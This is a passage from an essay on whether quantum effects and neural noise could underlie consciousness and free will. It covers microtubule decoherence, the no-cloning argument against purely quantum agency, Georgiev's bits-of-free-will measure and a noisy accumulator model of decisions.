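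Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and others recalculated the figure and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still well short of the roughly 25 milliseconds the theory needs, unless further mechanisms protect the states. The theory also relies on gravity to collapse the superpositions, which is a problem because physicists at Gran Sasso found less radiation than the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts.

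Supporters have pointed to new experiments on microtubules. In 2024 Philip Kurian's group at Howard University reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules respond collectively to ultraviolet light, a quantum effect called superradiance. That year Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The first result shows that warm proteins can display a quantum effect, but a very brief one that nobody has connected to the firing of neurons. The second suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but the drug stabilises the cell's internal skeleton, so it could delay unconsciousness for ordinary chemical reasons.

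In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that entangled phosphorus nuclei could influence neurons. The spins of these nuclei interact only weakly with their surroundings, so they might stay entangled for much longer than anything in a microtubule. Clusters of calcium and phosphate would carry the entangled nuclei into different neurons and later break up, releasing calcium that makes the neurons fire in a correlated way. Jedlicka considers this easier to test than earlier proposals, but nobody has yet found such entanglement in a brain.

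In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (October 2025), Adlam, McQueen and Waegell present a general argument against quantum theories of agency. They consider an agent made only of superpositions that evolve by the Schrödinger equation, with no decoherence or collapse. Such an agent would have to build a model of its surroundings, use it to predict what different actions would lead to, and reliably perform the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus, for instance, needs one copy of the model in which she walks and another in which she takes the bus.

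But quantum states cannot in general be copied:

1. Suppose that a device copies the state 0, giving 00, and the state 1, giving 11.
2. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so the device turns a sum of states into the sum of what it does to each.
3. Given (0 + 1)/√2, it therefore produces (00 + 11)/√2.
4. Two separate copies would instead be (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2, which is a different state.

The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. Imperfect copies are possible, but Adlam and colleagues argue that they are too inaccurate for an agent to use in deliberation. Even an agent that started with as many perfect copies as it wanted would fail at the final step, because no linear process can compare the simulated results and reliably carry out the best action.

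The argument seems sound for the agents it describes, so Penrose and Hameroff should explain which parts of deliberation are classical and what the quantum parts add. It does not apply to an ordinary brain with undetermined noise, because decoherence gives such a brain stable records that it can copy. Adlam and colleagues say that their account of agency is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism.

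### Free will in terabytes

Georgiev thinks that quantum chance not only reaches decisions but allows us to measure how free they are. If the laws of physics give the possible choices probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the amount of free will in the choice is

F = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

This is Shannon's formula for how much information someone gains, on average, by learning the result. A choice between vanilla and chocolate ice cream contains 1 bit of free will if both are equally likely, about 0.8 bits if the probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent, and none if one is certain. A cortical synapse with a release probability of 0.35 has 0.934 bits per spike. Georgiev multiplies this by more than 100 trillion synapses and by their rate of firing to get over 96 terabytes of free will per second for the cortex.

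The figure adds up the unpredictability of every synapse, including all the noise that averages out before a person does anything. It also depends on Georgiev's assumption that quantum chance governs each release. More fundamentally, the formula measures unpredictability from any source, so about 560 grams of radium would also produce 96 terabytes per second. Georgiev excludes the radium by applying the measure only to conscious agents, but then consciousness, not the number of bits, distinguishes choices from mere chance.

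The results for people are just as odd. Nora, who has a 99 per cent chance of getting up to drive her friend to the airport as she promised, has 0.08 bits of free will. She would have about twelve times as much if she were equally likely to leave him stranded, and none if her reasons made it certain that she would keep her promise.

### Arbitrary choices and considered ones

A two-sided version of the accumulator model gives an idea of which decisions noise can affect. Activity starts midway between two thresholds, one for each option, and drifts towards the better-supported option at an average rate *v* while noise of size σ pushes it back and forth. If each threshold is a distance *a* from the start, the probability of choosing the better-supported option is

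1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2va/σ².

The number *s* measures how strong the person's reasons are compared with the noise.

| s | Probability of choosing the better-supported option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4.6 | 99% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

When *s* is zero, noise alone determines the choice, as when someone has no preference between two identical tins on a shelf. Balaguer's customer, torn between cola and root beer, is perhaps in the same position. Her thirst may have determined that she would buy one of them, but not which. The influence of noise falls quickly as *s* increases, and at 10 noise would reverse only about one decision in 22,000. The model is greatly simplified, but it explains how the same brain can be unpredictable in trivial matters and dependable in serious ones.

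Some evidence suggests that the brain handles arbitrary and important choices differently. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. A readiness potential preceded the choice when both charities would receive the same amount regardless, but it was almost absent when the choice could decide which charity received a large donation. If Schurger and colleagues are right that the readiness potential reflects drifting noise, this suggests that noise matters less in decisions people care about. But noise may still be involved when this scalp signal is nearly absent, and some important decisions are also finely balanced.

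Noise can affect the timing of an action even when the action itself is almost certain. A driver who sees a child run into the road will brake, but perhaps 50 milliseconds sooner or later. At 100 kilometres an hour the car covers about 1.4 metres in that time, so whether the child survives might depend on chance.

In a long deliberation, chance could also affect which considerations come to mind. The woman with the job offer may follow her reasons strictly, but whether she remembers the miserable winters could depend on a small difference in neural activity that her reasons don't control. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Measuring it would require showing that an undetermined event changed what came to mind, and researchers can't yet do that even for the choice between two tins on a shelf.
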